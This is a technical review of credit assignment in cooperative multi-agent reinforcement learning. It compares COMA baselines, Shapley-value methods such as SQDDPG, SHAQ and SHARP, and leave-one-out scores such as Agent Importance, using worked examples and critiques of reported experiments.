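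A score of 0 is therefore ambiguous. An indispensable agent that always lifts receives 0, and so does an agent whose actions never affect anything. A lazy agent that never lifts while its partner always does also receives 0. The team loses 10 points because this agent doesn't lift, but its action and its baseline both have a value of 0.

The advantage can even be higher for the less reliable of two agents. Suppose one agent lifts half the time and the other lifts 90% of the time. When both lift, the first receives 5 and the second receives 1, although they did the same work and the load needed both. The advantage does identify unusual behaviour. If the second agent fails to lift while the first lifts, it receives 0 − 9 = −9, which means its action was 9 points worse than its average in that situation.

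Averaging an agent's advantages over many episodes doesn't measure its contribution to the team. For any fixed state and fixed actions by the others, the agent's advantages average to zero over its own policy, for the same reason that aristocrat utility does. With enough data, every agent's average is close to zero, however much it contributes.

The scores also don't have to add up to the team's return. When both agents lift half the time and both happen to lift, they score 5 each, which adds up to the 10 points they earned. If each lifts 90% of the time, the scores add up to 2, and at 100% they add up to 0. If the task needs three agents, each lifting half the time, and all three happen to lift, the scores add up to 15. Shapley values, by contrast, are guaranteed to add up to the return.

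Tasks with many steps add another difficulty, because COMA varies only one action and then assumes that all agents continue as usual. Suppose the agents can lift the load at any of twenty steps and would almost certainly do so at the next one. Waiting now only delays the lift briefly, so the critic's estimates for lifting and waiting are almost equal, and the advantage is near 0. Yet the team would lose the full 10 points if the load were never lifted. The advantage therefore doesn't measure the value of the whole policy, only that of a single choice.

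Redrawing more agents' actions doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline redraws both lifters' actions, and each lifts with probability p, the advantage becomes 10 − 10p². At p = 0.9, this is 1.9 instead of 1, but it is still 0 once both agents always lift.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses a baseline that removes the agent. With this baseline, an indispensable agent in the lifting example receives 10, rather than the 0 it receives under COMA. The paper proves, by the same argument as COMA's, that its baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided the result without the agent doesn't depend on what that agent did in the actual run. Both 0 and 10 are therefore legitimate training signals for the same agent, but the proof doesn't show that either number measures what the agent contributed.

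### Scores that rest on actions seldom tried

The examples so far assume an exact critic. In practice, the critic learns from the actions the team took and has to extrapolate to the alternatives in the baseline. If each agent lifts 99% of the time, this agent stands still while its partner lifts in only about one episode in a hundred. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) notes that the baseline measures an agent's contribution accurately only if the critic has trained enough on the alternative actions. That is harder with continuous actions, for which the paper proposes a learned default action instead.

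Castellini and colleagues checked COMA's critic against simulations. They took states and actions from the trained teams' behaviour, added others chosen at random, and estimated each true value by running the simulation 100 times. In the rover task, the critic overestimated most values, and its errors grew with team size even for familiar actions. In the predator task, the error became very low in larger teams, but the teams performed badly. They suspect that the critic had converged on the values of a poor policy and kept the agents following that policy.

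A critic can also predict returns well and still give the wrong credit. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 20 points across episodes, mostly through luck, and one agent's choice of action changes the return by 1 point. A critic with a typical error of 5 points explains about 94% of the variation in returns. But unless its errors are nearly the same for all of that agent's actions, they can easily hide the 1-point difference that the advantage is meant to measure.

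Moghaddasi found this pattern in four trained critics. At eight moments from each critic's episodes, Moghaddasi tried all 20 actions for each of the eight firefighting units, playing the episode to its end 16 times per action. The critics explained 91% to 95% of the variation in returns, but the errors in their credit were 9 to 16 times as large as the credit measured by replay. Scoring every action 0 would have been more accurate. With 64 replays per action, at moments earlier in the episodes, the ratio rose to between 20 and 42, because the extra replays removed noise that had inflated the measured credit.

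Other results point to the same weakness. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases, depending on the critic, all 20 actions had equal returns in every replay, but the critic still assigned credit. Each critic also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although these units do different jobs. Untrained critics did the same, so training had not made the rankings specific to the type of unit.

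This is strong evidence against reading the size of these critics' scores literally, though it comes from a single simulator. It is weaker evidence about whether the critics rank an agent's actions correctly. Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action for one critic, and even those results were too noisy to tell. An error in size alone does little harm to training here, because the learning algorithm rescales the advantages in each batch.

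Amato also objects to critics that receive the true state but not the agents' observation histories. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and agents can listen for it before opening a door. Listening helps because it makes them more certain where the tiger is. But a critic based only on the state has one value for "tiger on the left" and one for "tiger on the right", however often the agents have listened, so listening gets no credit for the information gained. Amato recommends critics that receive both the state and the histories.

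In teams of language models, reruns from restored text can replace the critic. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses them to carry out the comparison that COMA only estimates, including everything that happens after the action. This removes the critic's errors but does not change what COMA's baseline compares. If each rerun redraws the agent's action from its own policy, an agent that always lifts would lift again every time and still score 0.

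## How does the Shapley value split a result, and how do learning algorithms use it?

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Unlike difference rewards and COMA, the Shapley value also considers smaller teams with several agents missing at once, so it can credit agents that duplicate each other's work.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

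An agent's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders in which the agents could join the team one at a time. Its marginal contribution in a given order is the change in coalition value when it joins, which depends on which agents have already joined. The orders are used only for averaging, and in the task itself the agents still act at the same time.

In the running example, robot A has the only lifting arm, and the team earns 12 points if A works with B or C. The three robots can arrive in six orders.

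| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

A completes a working team in the four of six joining orders where B or C comes before it. B does so only in the order A, B, C.

Many orders put the same agents ahead of agent i, so the usual formula groups them by coalition:

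φᵢ(v) = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i, and n is the size of the team. The factor |S|! counts the orders in which the members of S can arrive before i, and (n − |S| − 1)! counts the orders in which the others can follow. For robot A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together, which gives

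(1/3)·0 + (1/6)·12 + (1/6)·12 + (1/3)·12 = 8.

With "stand still" as the default, a difference reward keeps only the last of these terms and gives it full weight, so it assigned 12, 0 and 0 to the same three robots.

### The properties that single it out

The Shapley value has four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(full team) − v(empty coalition).
- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same score.
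- **Null player:** an agent that adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- **Additivity:** if the outcome is the sum of two parts, such as points for deliveries and points for saving energy, an agent's score is the sum of its scores for the parts.

Efficiency holds because, in any order, each agent's contribution is measured from the value reached by the agents before it. The contributions in each order therefore add up to the full amount, and so do the agents' average contributions across all orders.

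No other rule has all four properties, and the running example shows why. Its coalition values are the sum of three parts: 12 points for A with B, 12 points for A with C, and a correction of −12 when all three are present. In the part for A with B, robot C is a null player and receives 0, and symmetry and efficiency give A and B 6 each. In the part for A with C, A and C likewise receive 6 each and B receives 0. The correction gives each robot −4. By additivity, A receives 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, B receives 6 + 0 − 4 = 2, and C receives 0 + 6 − 4 = 2. Any table of coalition values with 0 for the empty coalition breaks down into such parts in exactly one way, so the four properties determine every player's share.

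Other rules lack at least one of these properties. An equal split of 4 points each is efficient, symmetric and additive, but it would give an idle robot a share. Difference rewards have every property except efficiency.

The economist Peyton Young found a shorter list of conditions, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the approach to his 1985 work. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies monotonicity. Under monotonicity, if an agent's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its score must be at least as large too. An agent's score therefore depends only on its own marginal contributions. An equal split violates monotonicity. In the warehouse with four robots and 30 parcels, it gives each robot 7.5 points. If one working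 robot brings four fewer parcels, every robot loses one point, including those that work exactly as before.

### Where the coalition values come from

These properties determine the split only after someone has chosen v. Running a trained team gives only the full team's value. The values of smaller teams depend on what replaces the missing agents, whether the remaining agents may adapt, and which outcome is measured.

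Suppose a simple program that steadies the load stands in for B and C, instead of an idle robot. A then earns 12 with no help from the real B or C, and the Shapley values become 12, 0 and 0. Both this split and the earlier 8, 2 and 2 satisfy every property on the list. The fairness of a Shapley split therefore concerns only how it divides the values in a given table of coalition values, and doesn't show that the table is the right one.

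A simulator can measure coalition values by running the smaller teams, but a team of ten has 1,024 coalitions, and their values change whenever the policies do. So algorithms that use the Shapley value in training have mostly estimated it with neural networks. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one variant from 2022, in which Han and colleagues predicted coalition values with learned models of the environment and its reward. The same paper attributes the unstable training of earlier Shapley methods to the large number of coalition values they have to learn. It proposes training the scores to satisfy the axioms, without computing the Shapley formula. Such a method still needs information about smaller teams, because the axioms alone can't distinguish a split of 8, 2 and 2 from one of 12, 0 and 0.

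### Shapley Q-value: a network for marginal contributions

*Shapley Q-value* introduced SQDDPG, one of the first algorithms to build the Shapley value into the training of deep networks. In its theory, v(S) is the expected return when only the agents in S act, starting from the current state and the actions they have just chosen. A marginal contribution is then the difference between two such returns. The paper describes learning both returns as difficult and unstable, so SQDDPG trains a network for each agent that outputs the marginal contribution directly. The network receives the state, the agent's action and the actions of a coalition, with zeros in place of all other agents' actions. To score an agent, SQDDPG draws random coalitions with the probabilities in the Shapley formula and averages the network's outputs.

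All the agents act at every step of training, so the smaller teams exist only as inputs to these networks. The algorithm adjusts the networks until the sum of the agents' scores matches the global reward plus the discounted sum for the next step. As with VDN, many splits satisfy this constraint. Training pushes the scores towards efficiency, but it never compares the networks' outputs with what happens when an agent is missing.

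The theory also assumes that the game is convex, meaning that an agent's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. Shapley proved in 1971 that in such games his value lies in the core, the set of splits that give every coalition at least as much as it could earn by itself. *Shapley Q-value* relies on this result to argue that its credits can lead a team to the highest global reward. But the paper states only a weaker condition, superadditivity, which requires that two separate coalitions earn at least as much together as apart.

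The running example is superadditive but not convex, because B adds 12 when it joins A alone and nothing when it joins A and C. The Shapley split gives A and B a total of 8 + 2 = 10, although they could earn 12 without C. The split is therefore outside the core, which here contains only the split that gives A all 12. If any two of three robots could do the job, the game would still be superadditive, but the core would be empty. Teams with interchangeable members are common, so this seriously restricts the guarantee.

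The derivation has another gap, which also affects convex games. The paper assumes the team's total is highest when each agent maximises its own Shapley value. Suppose robot A can either do a small job that earns 6 alone, or hold one end of a beam, which earns 10 if robot B holds the other end and nothing otherwise. B earns nothing alone.

| A's choice | A adds when alone | A adds to B | A's Shapley value | Team's reward |
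|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small job | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Beam | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

An agent that maximises its exact Shapley value picks the small job, and the team scores 4 points less than if it had picked the beam. With a difference reward, the agent would get 6 for the small job and 10 for the beam, so it would choose the beam. In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, the Shapley value of an action is not an aligned reward, because it gives weight to how the action would do in teams that don't exist during training. So a more accurate Shapley estimate is not necessarily a better training signal.

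In its experiments, SQDDPG did somewhat better than COMA, MADDPG (which gives each agent a critic that sees the whole team) and two kinds of independent learner. It learned fastest in a task where three agents had to spread out over three targets, and in one where three predators chased a randomly moving prey. In the hardest version of a traffic task, with up to 20 cars, SQDDPG avoided collisions in 87.0% of episodes, COMA in 85.3% and MADDPG in 84.2%. In the easiest version, MADDPG was ahead by half a percentage point. The paper gives no error margins for these rates. SQDDPG sampled only one coalition per score in the predator and traffic tasks, so its success there doesn't depend on a close approximation of the average.

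### Does closeness to the prey show that the credit is fair?

*Shapley Q-value* also evaluates the credits themselves in the predator task, where the global reward was minus the distance from the prey to the nearest predator, plus 10 for a capture. The paper argues that a predator closer to the prey contributes more, so it correlates each predator's credit with the inverse of its distance to the prey over 1,000 samples. The correlation was 0.32 for SQDDPG, 0.13 for COMA and at most 0.05 for the other methods. The paper concludes that SQDDPG assigns credit fairly.

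A correlation of 0.32 means that a linear relation with inverse distance accounts for about 10% of the variation in the credits. Closeness to the prey is a reasonable proxy for usefulness in this task, but any score that rises near the prey would pass the test, even if it didn't resemble a Shapley value. The experimenters could have checked directly, because three predators form only eight coalitions. They could have kept some predators still, measured the returns and compared the resulting Shapley values with the networks' scores.

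In *STAS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the distance test in 2024 and obtained 0.36 for their own method and 0.27 for SQDDPG. STAS is designed for tasks in which the team receives its whole reward at the end of the episode. It divides that return over time steps as well as agents, using attention networks that can mask teammates to imitate smaller coalitions. In a game where two agents had to unlock each other's rooms in the right order before they could reach a treasure, STAS teams succeeded in about 90% of episodes after 30,000 training episodes, while SQDDPG needed 60,000 to reach about 65%. The signal clearly helped learning, but the episode's return constrains the individual scores even less than in SQDDPG, because with three agents and 25 steps, training fits the sum of 75 scores to one number.

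### SHAQ: equal credit for optimal actions

*SHAQ* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory with the Markov Shapley value. Here v(S) is the highest expected return that the members of S could achieve with any policies. An agent's marginal contribution therefore measures its worth to teammates who could fully retrain without it, which may be much less than a team with fixed policies would lose if the agent left.

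Like VDN, the training algorithm SHAQ fits a sum of the agents' ratings of their own actions to the team's return. When an agent takes an action other than the one it rates highest, SHAQ multiplies the agent's rating of that action by a learned factor of at least 1. It computes this factor from the ratings that teammates in randomly drawn coalitions give their own actions. When all the agents take their highest-rated actions, every factor is 1 and the sum equals VDN's. The calculation does not use coalition values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that information about coalitions "might be unknown" in many settings, and they train on the global reward alone.

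The paper claims that the best Markov Shapley value lies in the core, but the condition it places on the game again concerns coalitions with no members in common. The running example meets that condition, yet its Shapley split is still outside the core.

SHAQ's equations also imply that when all agents act optimally, each receives an equal share of the team's value, in the paper's words "regardless of their roles". In the running example, the shares would be 4, 4 and 4, while the Shapley formula gives 8, 2 and 2. Even an agent that can't affect the outcome would receive 4, which would violate the null-player property. The paper includes a correction term meant to handle such agents, but its conditions require every correction to be zero or positive and a positively weighted sum of them to be zero, so every correction must be zero.

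SHAQ performed well as a training method. In one test, eight predators hunted eight prey on a grid, and each capture required two predators at once. When one predator tried alone and failed, the team lost between 0.5 and 2 points, depending on the version. SHAQ solved every version. It also beat all the other methods in five of six hard StarCraft battles and came second to a variant of QMIX in the sixth. Each result comes from five runs.

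The evidence that SHAQ's credits are interpretable comes from a few pictured moments. In the predator task, two agents capturing a prey had credits of 4.3 and 4.1, two next to a prey but not capturing it had 3.3 and 3.1, and two far from any prey had 2.8 and 2.5. In a battle of three marines in which the agents often acted at random, a marine that was out of range and facing away from the enemy had a credit of 0.84, while the other two had 5.3 and 4.1. Wang and colleagues treat 0.84 as close to zero, the credit a useless agent should get. They say the marine with 5.3 got more credit than the one with 4.1 because it had taken more enemy fire.

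These readings are plausible, but nobody tested them by removing a marine and measuring how much the team lost. When all three marines took their highest-rated actions, SHAQ's scores were 5.59, 5.48 and 5.54. Wang and colleagues count this as confirmation because their theory predicts equal credit, but VDN's scores at the same moment were also nearly equal, at 5.65, 5.58 and 5.62. They report that VDN loses this near-equality in more complicated battles while SHAQ keeps it. An observer can't use scores that are equal by design to identify which agents a well-trained team depends on.

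### Shapley Counterfactual Credits: removing actions from a critic

*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) computes marginal contributions using a critic for the whole team. It defines v(S) as the drop in the critic's estimate when the chosen actions of every agent in S are replaced with zeros. Removing agents from the full team gives the same Shapley values as adding them one by one, because every order of removal is an order of arrival in reverse. The method does not assume that the game is convex. Each agent's own network learns to predict that agent's credit, and the agent uses those predictions to choose actions.

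Unlike SQDDPG's networks, the critic gives an explicit estimate for each reduced set of actions, but training provides little support for those estimates. If the critic receives each action in the usual format, a row of zeros with a single one, then an all-zero row doesn't correspond to any action in the game and never occurs in training. COMA has a similar problem with seldom-tried actions, but it is more extreme here because the formula relies on inputs in which several agents have no action at all.

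Li and colleagues drew five random subsets for each agent at each step but don't state the probabilities they used. If every subset was equally likely, the average estimates the Banzhaf index, not the Shapley value. They chose five by comparing win rates in one easy battle, where four samples already did well enough, and didn't check how accurate the credits were.

The table shows average win percentages in StarCraft II. QPD, an earlier method, uses the same critic and divides its output among the agents by following the critic's gradients.

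| Battle | QMIX | COMA | SQDDPG | QPD | Shapley Counterfactual Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 100 | 96 | 65 | 99 | 99 |
| 8 marines | 100 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 100 | 45 | 55 | 98 | 100 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 90 | 15 | 2 | 72 | 60 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 67 | 3 | 1 | 80 | 90 |
| The same team against one extra zealot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

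The method led in the last two battles and fell well behind in the one with a colossus, a powerful unit that both sides had to attack first. Li and colleagues suggest that individual skill mattered more than cooperation in that battle. SQDDPG, which had done well in small tasks, almost never won the three largest battles. The comparison with QPD gave mixed results, and it comes closest to isolating the effect of the credit rule because both methods use the same critic.

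In a more direct test, Li and colleagues replaced the Shapley average with the removal of one agent at a time. The Shapley version learned better in the two marine battles and no better in the one with stalkers and zealots, and its results varied less from run to run. They ran this comparison only in the three easiest battles, so it doesn't show whether averaging over coalitions produced the gains in the two hardest.

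### SHARP: marginal credit for teams of language models

Recent work applies these ideas to teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training a planner that breaks a question into subtasks and workers that carry them out with tools such as web search. One language model plays every role, with different instructions for each. Every agent's reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

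- **accuracy**, which is 1 for every agent if the team's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with weight 0.9;
- **marginal credit**, which depends on how the agent's work affected that result, also with weight 0.9;
- **tool use**, the average validity of the agent's tool calls, with weight 0.1.

For each question, the program generates eight attempts and compares an agent's reward in each attempt with that agent's average.

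The SHARP paper gives the Shapley formula and then replaces it with something simpler. A worker's credit is the accuracy of the team's attempt minus the accuracy when the program masks that worker's contribution and keeps the rest. This is a leave-one-out score of 1, 0 or −1. The planner's credit is the average of the workers' positive credits multiplied by a constant, and is calculated without removing the planner. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes SHARP as "sampled coalition-based attribution", but the published formula samples no coalitions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) likewise attributes Shapley sampling to a method with the same three rewards as SHARP.

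The difference matters when workers depend on each other. If two workers each find evidence that is enough on its own to answer a question, SHARP gives both a credit of 0, while their Shapley values are ½ each. If both findings are needed to answer the question, SHARP gives each worker 1, while their Shapley values are again ½ each.

In tests with the language model Qwen3-8B, SHARP had the highest score on all four main benchmarks, which test question answering with search and other tools. It averaged 32.56, while the best rival, MATPO, which trains with a shared reward, averaged 30.81. That is a lead of 1.75 points, or about 6%. The paper's headline gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over multi-agent systems are larger because they are relative to the mean score of several baselines, some of them untrained.

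The experiment most relevant to credit used MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Accuracy was 47.00% without marginal credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only, and 50.76% with both. The test set had 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight more correct answers, which is encouraging but too few to show how much the credit term contributes.

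*Who Deserves the Reward?* also uses the credits to describe the trained team, calling workers with positive credit useful and those with negative credit harmful. After SHARP training, 12.96% of worker calls were useful, up from 11.03%, and 4.40% were harmful, down from 5.48%. The remaining calls, about 83%, had a credit of 0. The paper suggests that many of these may be redundant or neutral, but a leave-one-out score can't distinguish the two, because it is 0 both for a worker that did nothing and for each of two workers that found the same fact.

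The sign of a credit reflects a worker's effect on the grader's verdict, which can differ from the accuracy of the worker's report. In one of the paper's case studies, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that no formal parties existed yet, and the team answered accordingly. With the worker's report masked, the planner placed Jefferson in the tradition of the Democratic-Republicans, a party that formed about a decade later. The paper presents this worker as its example of a harmful one, but the grader's expected answer was historically dubious.

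*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full Shapley calculation for such teams but reports no experiments. It defines v(S) as the system's score when the agents in S work normally and the others follow a baseline, such as staying silent or using an untrained copy of the model. The procedure replays the original conversation up to the first turn of an agent outside S and lets the remaining agents write new messages from there. A judge then labels each message, and the labels divide an agent's credit among its messages. Yang and colleagues state that the agents' credits add up to the system's score, which is true only if the system scores 0 when every agent follows the baseline.

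## What have these scores shown about trained teams?

Researchers who used Shapley credits in training seldom checked them against what the team earned when an agent was missing. Heuillet and colleagues built their method on that comparison. They treat the agents of a trained team as players in a cooperative game, and the global reward for a whole episode as the payout. To score an agent, they draw a random coalition that includes it and play one episode, then play another with only the rest of the coalition and record how much the reward changed. The agent's score is the average change over many such pairs of episodes, 1,000 in most of the experiments.

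### Scores and catches in a predator-prey game

In the first two experiments, three predators chase one prey. The predators earn a reward for catching it and lose points for leaving the screen or hitting an obstacle. Heuillet and colleagues trained five such teams with MADDPG and compared each predator's Shapley value with how often it caught the prey.

In the first experiment, all three predators had a speed of 1.0 and the prey had a speed of 1.3. Although the predators were equally fast, their numbers of catches differed considerably over 10,000 episodes. Ranking them by Shapley value gave the same order as ranking them by catches. Heuillet and colleagues suggest that the shared reward explains the unequal performance, because MADDPG rewards every predator for a catch, whoever makes it.

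These figures are averages over the five teams, with 2,000 episodes each. Predators of equal speed differ only in their labels, so the same label can belong to the best hunter in one team and the worst in another. Averaging over teams mixes those roles, and with only five teams, some of the remaining differences may be due to chance.

In the second experiment, the predators had different speeds. The slow one moved at 0.2, the medium one at 0.8 and the fast one at 2.0, which is faster than the prey. Faster predators made more catches and had higher Shapley values. When the researchers varied a single predator's speed, its Shapley value rose with its speed. This is stronger evidence than the equal-speed result because speed ought to affect an agent's contribution, and changing it changed the score as expected.

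Catches are an imperfect standard, though. A predator that drives the prey towards a teammate may contribute a great deal and catch nothing. Heuillet and colleagues similarly warn that rewarding only the top contributor overlooks strategies in which every agent was critical. In a team with such a strategy, correct Shapley values should rank the agents differently from catch counts. The two experiments cover only teams where the two rankings agreed, so counting catches would have ranked those agents just as well.

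### Sampled and exact values

Because there were only three predators, Heuillet and colleagues could also apply the Shapley formula in full. They estimated each coalition's value from 1,000 episodes, so the full-formula values still contain some noise. When the predators had equal speeds, the sampled scores differed from the full-formula values by 5% on average. When their speeds were unequal, the difference was 8% for the medium and fast predators and 53% for the slow one.

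The 53% error is less alarming than it looks because the slow predator's value is close to zero. An error of 1 point is 2% of a score of 50 but 50% of a score of 2. Someone who wants to know whether a weak agent contributes a little or nothing needs the error in points of reward, not in per cent.

The comparison was also easy for sampling. Each predator can join only four different coalitions of the others, so 1,000 draws cover each one many times, and the error comes mostly from chance within the episodes. In a team of twenty, each agent can join more than 500,000 coalitions. The sampled average can still be accurate, but its error will also depend on how much the agent's contribution varies between coalitions, which these experiments hardly tested.

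It is also unclear what the program estimates, because the published algorithm uses a random coalition without specifying the probability of each one. As with Shapley Counterfactual Credits, the average may estimate the Banzhaf index instead of the Shapley value. Part of the 5% and 8% gaps would then come from the difference in definition, not from sampling error.

### The idle agent in Harvest

The most useful result comes from Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples. Apples grow back only if the agents leave some on the tree, so a greedy team destroys its own supply. Heuillet and colleagues trained the default team of six agents with a standard algorithm, A3C. They suspected beforehand that six might be too many for a map of 39 by 15 squares.

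Five agents received nearly equal Shapley values, and the sixth received a value close to zero. The researchers then watched the team play and saw the sixth agent wander around the map without picking any apples, sometimes hitting the border, which cost it points. When they removed it from the map, the global reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' scores hardly changed. If a team of idle agents earns nothing, the Shapley values must add up to that reward, which is about 90 for each of the five.

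A score near zero can mean that an agent contributes little, or that it helps some coalitions and harms others by the same amount. Here, watching the agent and removing it both suggested that it contributed little. SHAQ did not check the marines in its pictured battle this way.

The removal test is not fully independent of the score, however, because the Shapley value already includes the difference between the full team and the team with this agent standing still. Taking the agent off the map repeats that comparison more realistically, since a standing agent can still block a path. The test confirms that this trained team didn't need its sixth member. Heuillet and colleagues also suggest that training only five agents could be enough, which is plausible, but they would have had to train a team of five to find out, because the sixth agent may have affected what the others learned.

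They also tracked the scores during training in Harvest, with 500 samples per score. At episode 2,000, an index of equality between the agents fell, and the Shapley values showed that one agent was contributing less than the others. The index alone does not identify that agent, but it is calculated from each agent's own reward, so anyone who can compute it could also have looked up which agent had the low reward. Shapley values need only the global reward, so they would be most useful in a game where nobody can record individual rewards.

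In the same experiment, the average of the agents' Shapley values rose and fell with the team's total reward. This isn't evidence that the individual scores are right, because the efficiency property guarantees that their average follows the total even if the split between the agents is wrong.

### Agent Importance: averaging one-step differences

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, proposed a simpler score. They compute a difference reward for each agent at every time step and average it over an evaluation:

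Agent Importanceᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ [r(t) − r₋ᵢ(t)].

Here T is the number of time steps, r(t) is the global reward at step t, and r₋ᵢ(t) is the reward the team would have received at that step if agent i had done nothing.

Computing the second reward requires returning to the same moment, which most simulators don't allow. Mahjoub and colleagues therefore copy the whole simulator once per agent before each step. In the original, every agent takes its chosen action. In agent i's copy, agent i does nothing and the others act as they did in the original. The program records the difference between the two rewards, and the episode continues from the original. In their main experiments, they ran this evaluation at 201 points during training, with 32 episodes at each, to plot how the scores changed as the team learned.

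The Agent Importance paper presents its score as an efficient estimate of the Shapley value and acknowledges that the two are not mathematically equivalent. Like any leave-one-out score, Agent Importance can diverge from the Shapley value when agents duplicate or depend on each other. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so in practice.

### How well the scores matched individual rewards

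Mahjoub and colleagues chose two tasks in which the simulator also records each agent's individual reward. The agents learn without seeing these rewards, so the researchers can use them to check the scores.

- In level-based foraging, agents with different levels move around a grid and collect food. Each item has a level too, and the agents next to it can collect it only if their combined level is high enough. Positions and levels change at random from one episode to the next.
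- In a simulated warehouse, robots bring requested shelves to a delivery point and then take them back. They earn a reward only on delivery.

With four agents trained by VDN in each task, Mahjoub and colleagues report correlations of about 0.98 to 1.00 between Agent Importance, the Shapley value and the individual rewards. These correlations are limited evidence about how credit was split among the agents, because the paper calculates them for each agent separately. They reflect whether two measures of one agent rise and fall together, and don't compare that agent with its teammates. All members of a team tend to earn more as it learns, so a rule that gave each agent a quarter of the global reward could also correlate strongly, over the course of training, with what each agent earned.

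A more direct ranking test counts how often a measure gives an agent the same rank within the team as its individual reward does. With VDN, Agent Importance rarely disagreed with the individual rewards, and the Shapley value was somewhat more consistent with them.

In the warehouse, both measures became less accurate once a team had some success. For MAPPO and MAA2C, even the Shapley value's agreement with the individual rewards could fall below 90%. Mahjoub and colleagues attribute the errors to the many time steps with zero reward. Teams that rarely deliver are too easy a test of the measures, because every measure gives every agent 0 when nobody delivers. Across the three warehouse tasks, VDN's average return was 0.07 on a scale where MAPPO reached 0.83, so the near-perfect warehouse correlations in the headline result come from an algorithm that had hardly learned the task.

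The researchers also built a foraging task in which three agents always had levels 1, 2 and 3. Higher-level agents can collect more kinds of food, so they should contribute more. Agent Importance ranked the three in the expected order, with scores in roughly the expected proportions. Like the experiment with predator speeds, this test varies an agent's ability directly, so it is better evidence than the correlations.

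The StarCraft battles have no individual rewards to compare with, so Mahjoub and colleagues treated the Shapley value as the truth. They used SMAClite, a Python reimplementation of the battles, because the original game engine is hard to copy. For three marines, Agent Importance and the Shapley value ranked the agents alike almost every time. In a team of two stalkers and three zealots, agreement stayed near 100% for the zealots but fell to 90% for the stalkers, which would happen if the two stalkers swapped places in one comparison out of ten. They suggest that Agent Importance may go wrong for closely related agents because it leaves out the smaller coalitions.

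### Credit for preparation

All these comparisons miss the later effects of an agent's actions. Agent Importance, like other difference rewards of its kind, covers only one step. The study's Shapley values also compare coalitions at a single step, and the individual rewards go to whichever agents are collecting or delivering when the reward arrives.

Suppose one warehouse robot clears a blocked aisle at step 1. A second robot then drives through the aisle and delivers a shelf at step 5, which earns 1 point. Without the first robot, the aisle would have stayed blocked and the team would have earned nothing.

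| Measure, added up over the five steps | Robot that clears the aisle | Robot that delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0 | 1 |
| One-step difference rewards | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values of each step's reward | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the whole episode's reward | ½ | ½ |

The first three measures agree perfectly, but all three miss the contribution of the robot that cleared the aisle. High correlations between them are therefore not evidence that preparation is unimportant. Heuillet and colleagues' method replays whole episodes, as in the last row, so it can capture the effects of preparation.

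The omission may matter little for many teams. A robot that fetches and delivers a shelf alone gets the full point at the delivery step, so its total is correct even though every earlier step scores 0. The error becomes serious when one agent prepares what another completes.

One of Mahjoub and colleagues' own examples suggests such a case. In a battle called MMM2, a team of marines, marauders and a medivac (a flying unit that heals others) fights a larger enemy force. Citing earlier work, they say the best strategy requires some marines to die early. These marines can't add to the reward afterwards, so their Agent Importance is low, which Mahjoub and colleagues treat as correct. But if the strategy needs their deaths, they contribute more than the damage they inflict while alive. The medivac poses a similar problem, because a healed marine inflicts the extra damage only at later steps.

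### Can the scores explain why a team does badly?

Mahjoub and colleagues then used Agent Importance to look for the causes of some puzzling benchmark results. In single-agent learning, PPO, the algorithm behind MAPPO, usually beats A2C, the algorithm behind MAA2C. MAPPO also beat MAA2C in the warehouse, with an average return of 0.83 against 0.41, but in foraging MAA2C did better, with 0.95 against 0.85.

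The paper plotted each agent's importance in a foraging task with three agents and five items of food. By the end of training, the MAA2C agents had more similar scores than the MAPPO agents. Since levels change at random in every episode, no agent should matter more than another on average. The paper concludes that MAA2C had learned to treat all agents as equally important, and suggests that this may be why it performed better.

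A similar pattern appeared with parameter sharing, in which all agents use one neural network that takes the agent's number as an extra input. In another foraging task, the importance scores were more even with a shared network than with separate ones. A few agents dominated the teams with separate networks, especially under VDN and IQL, a method in which each agent learns action values from its own experience. Those teams also earned less reward.

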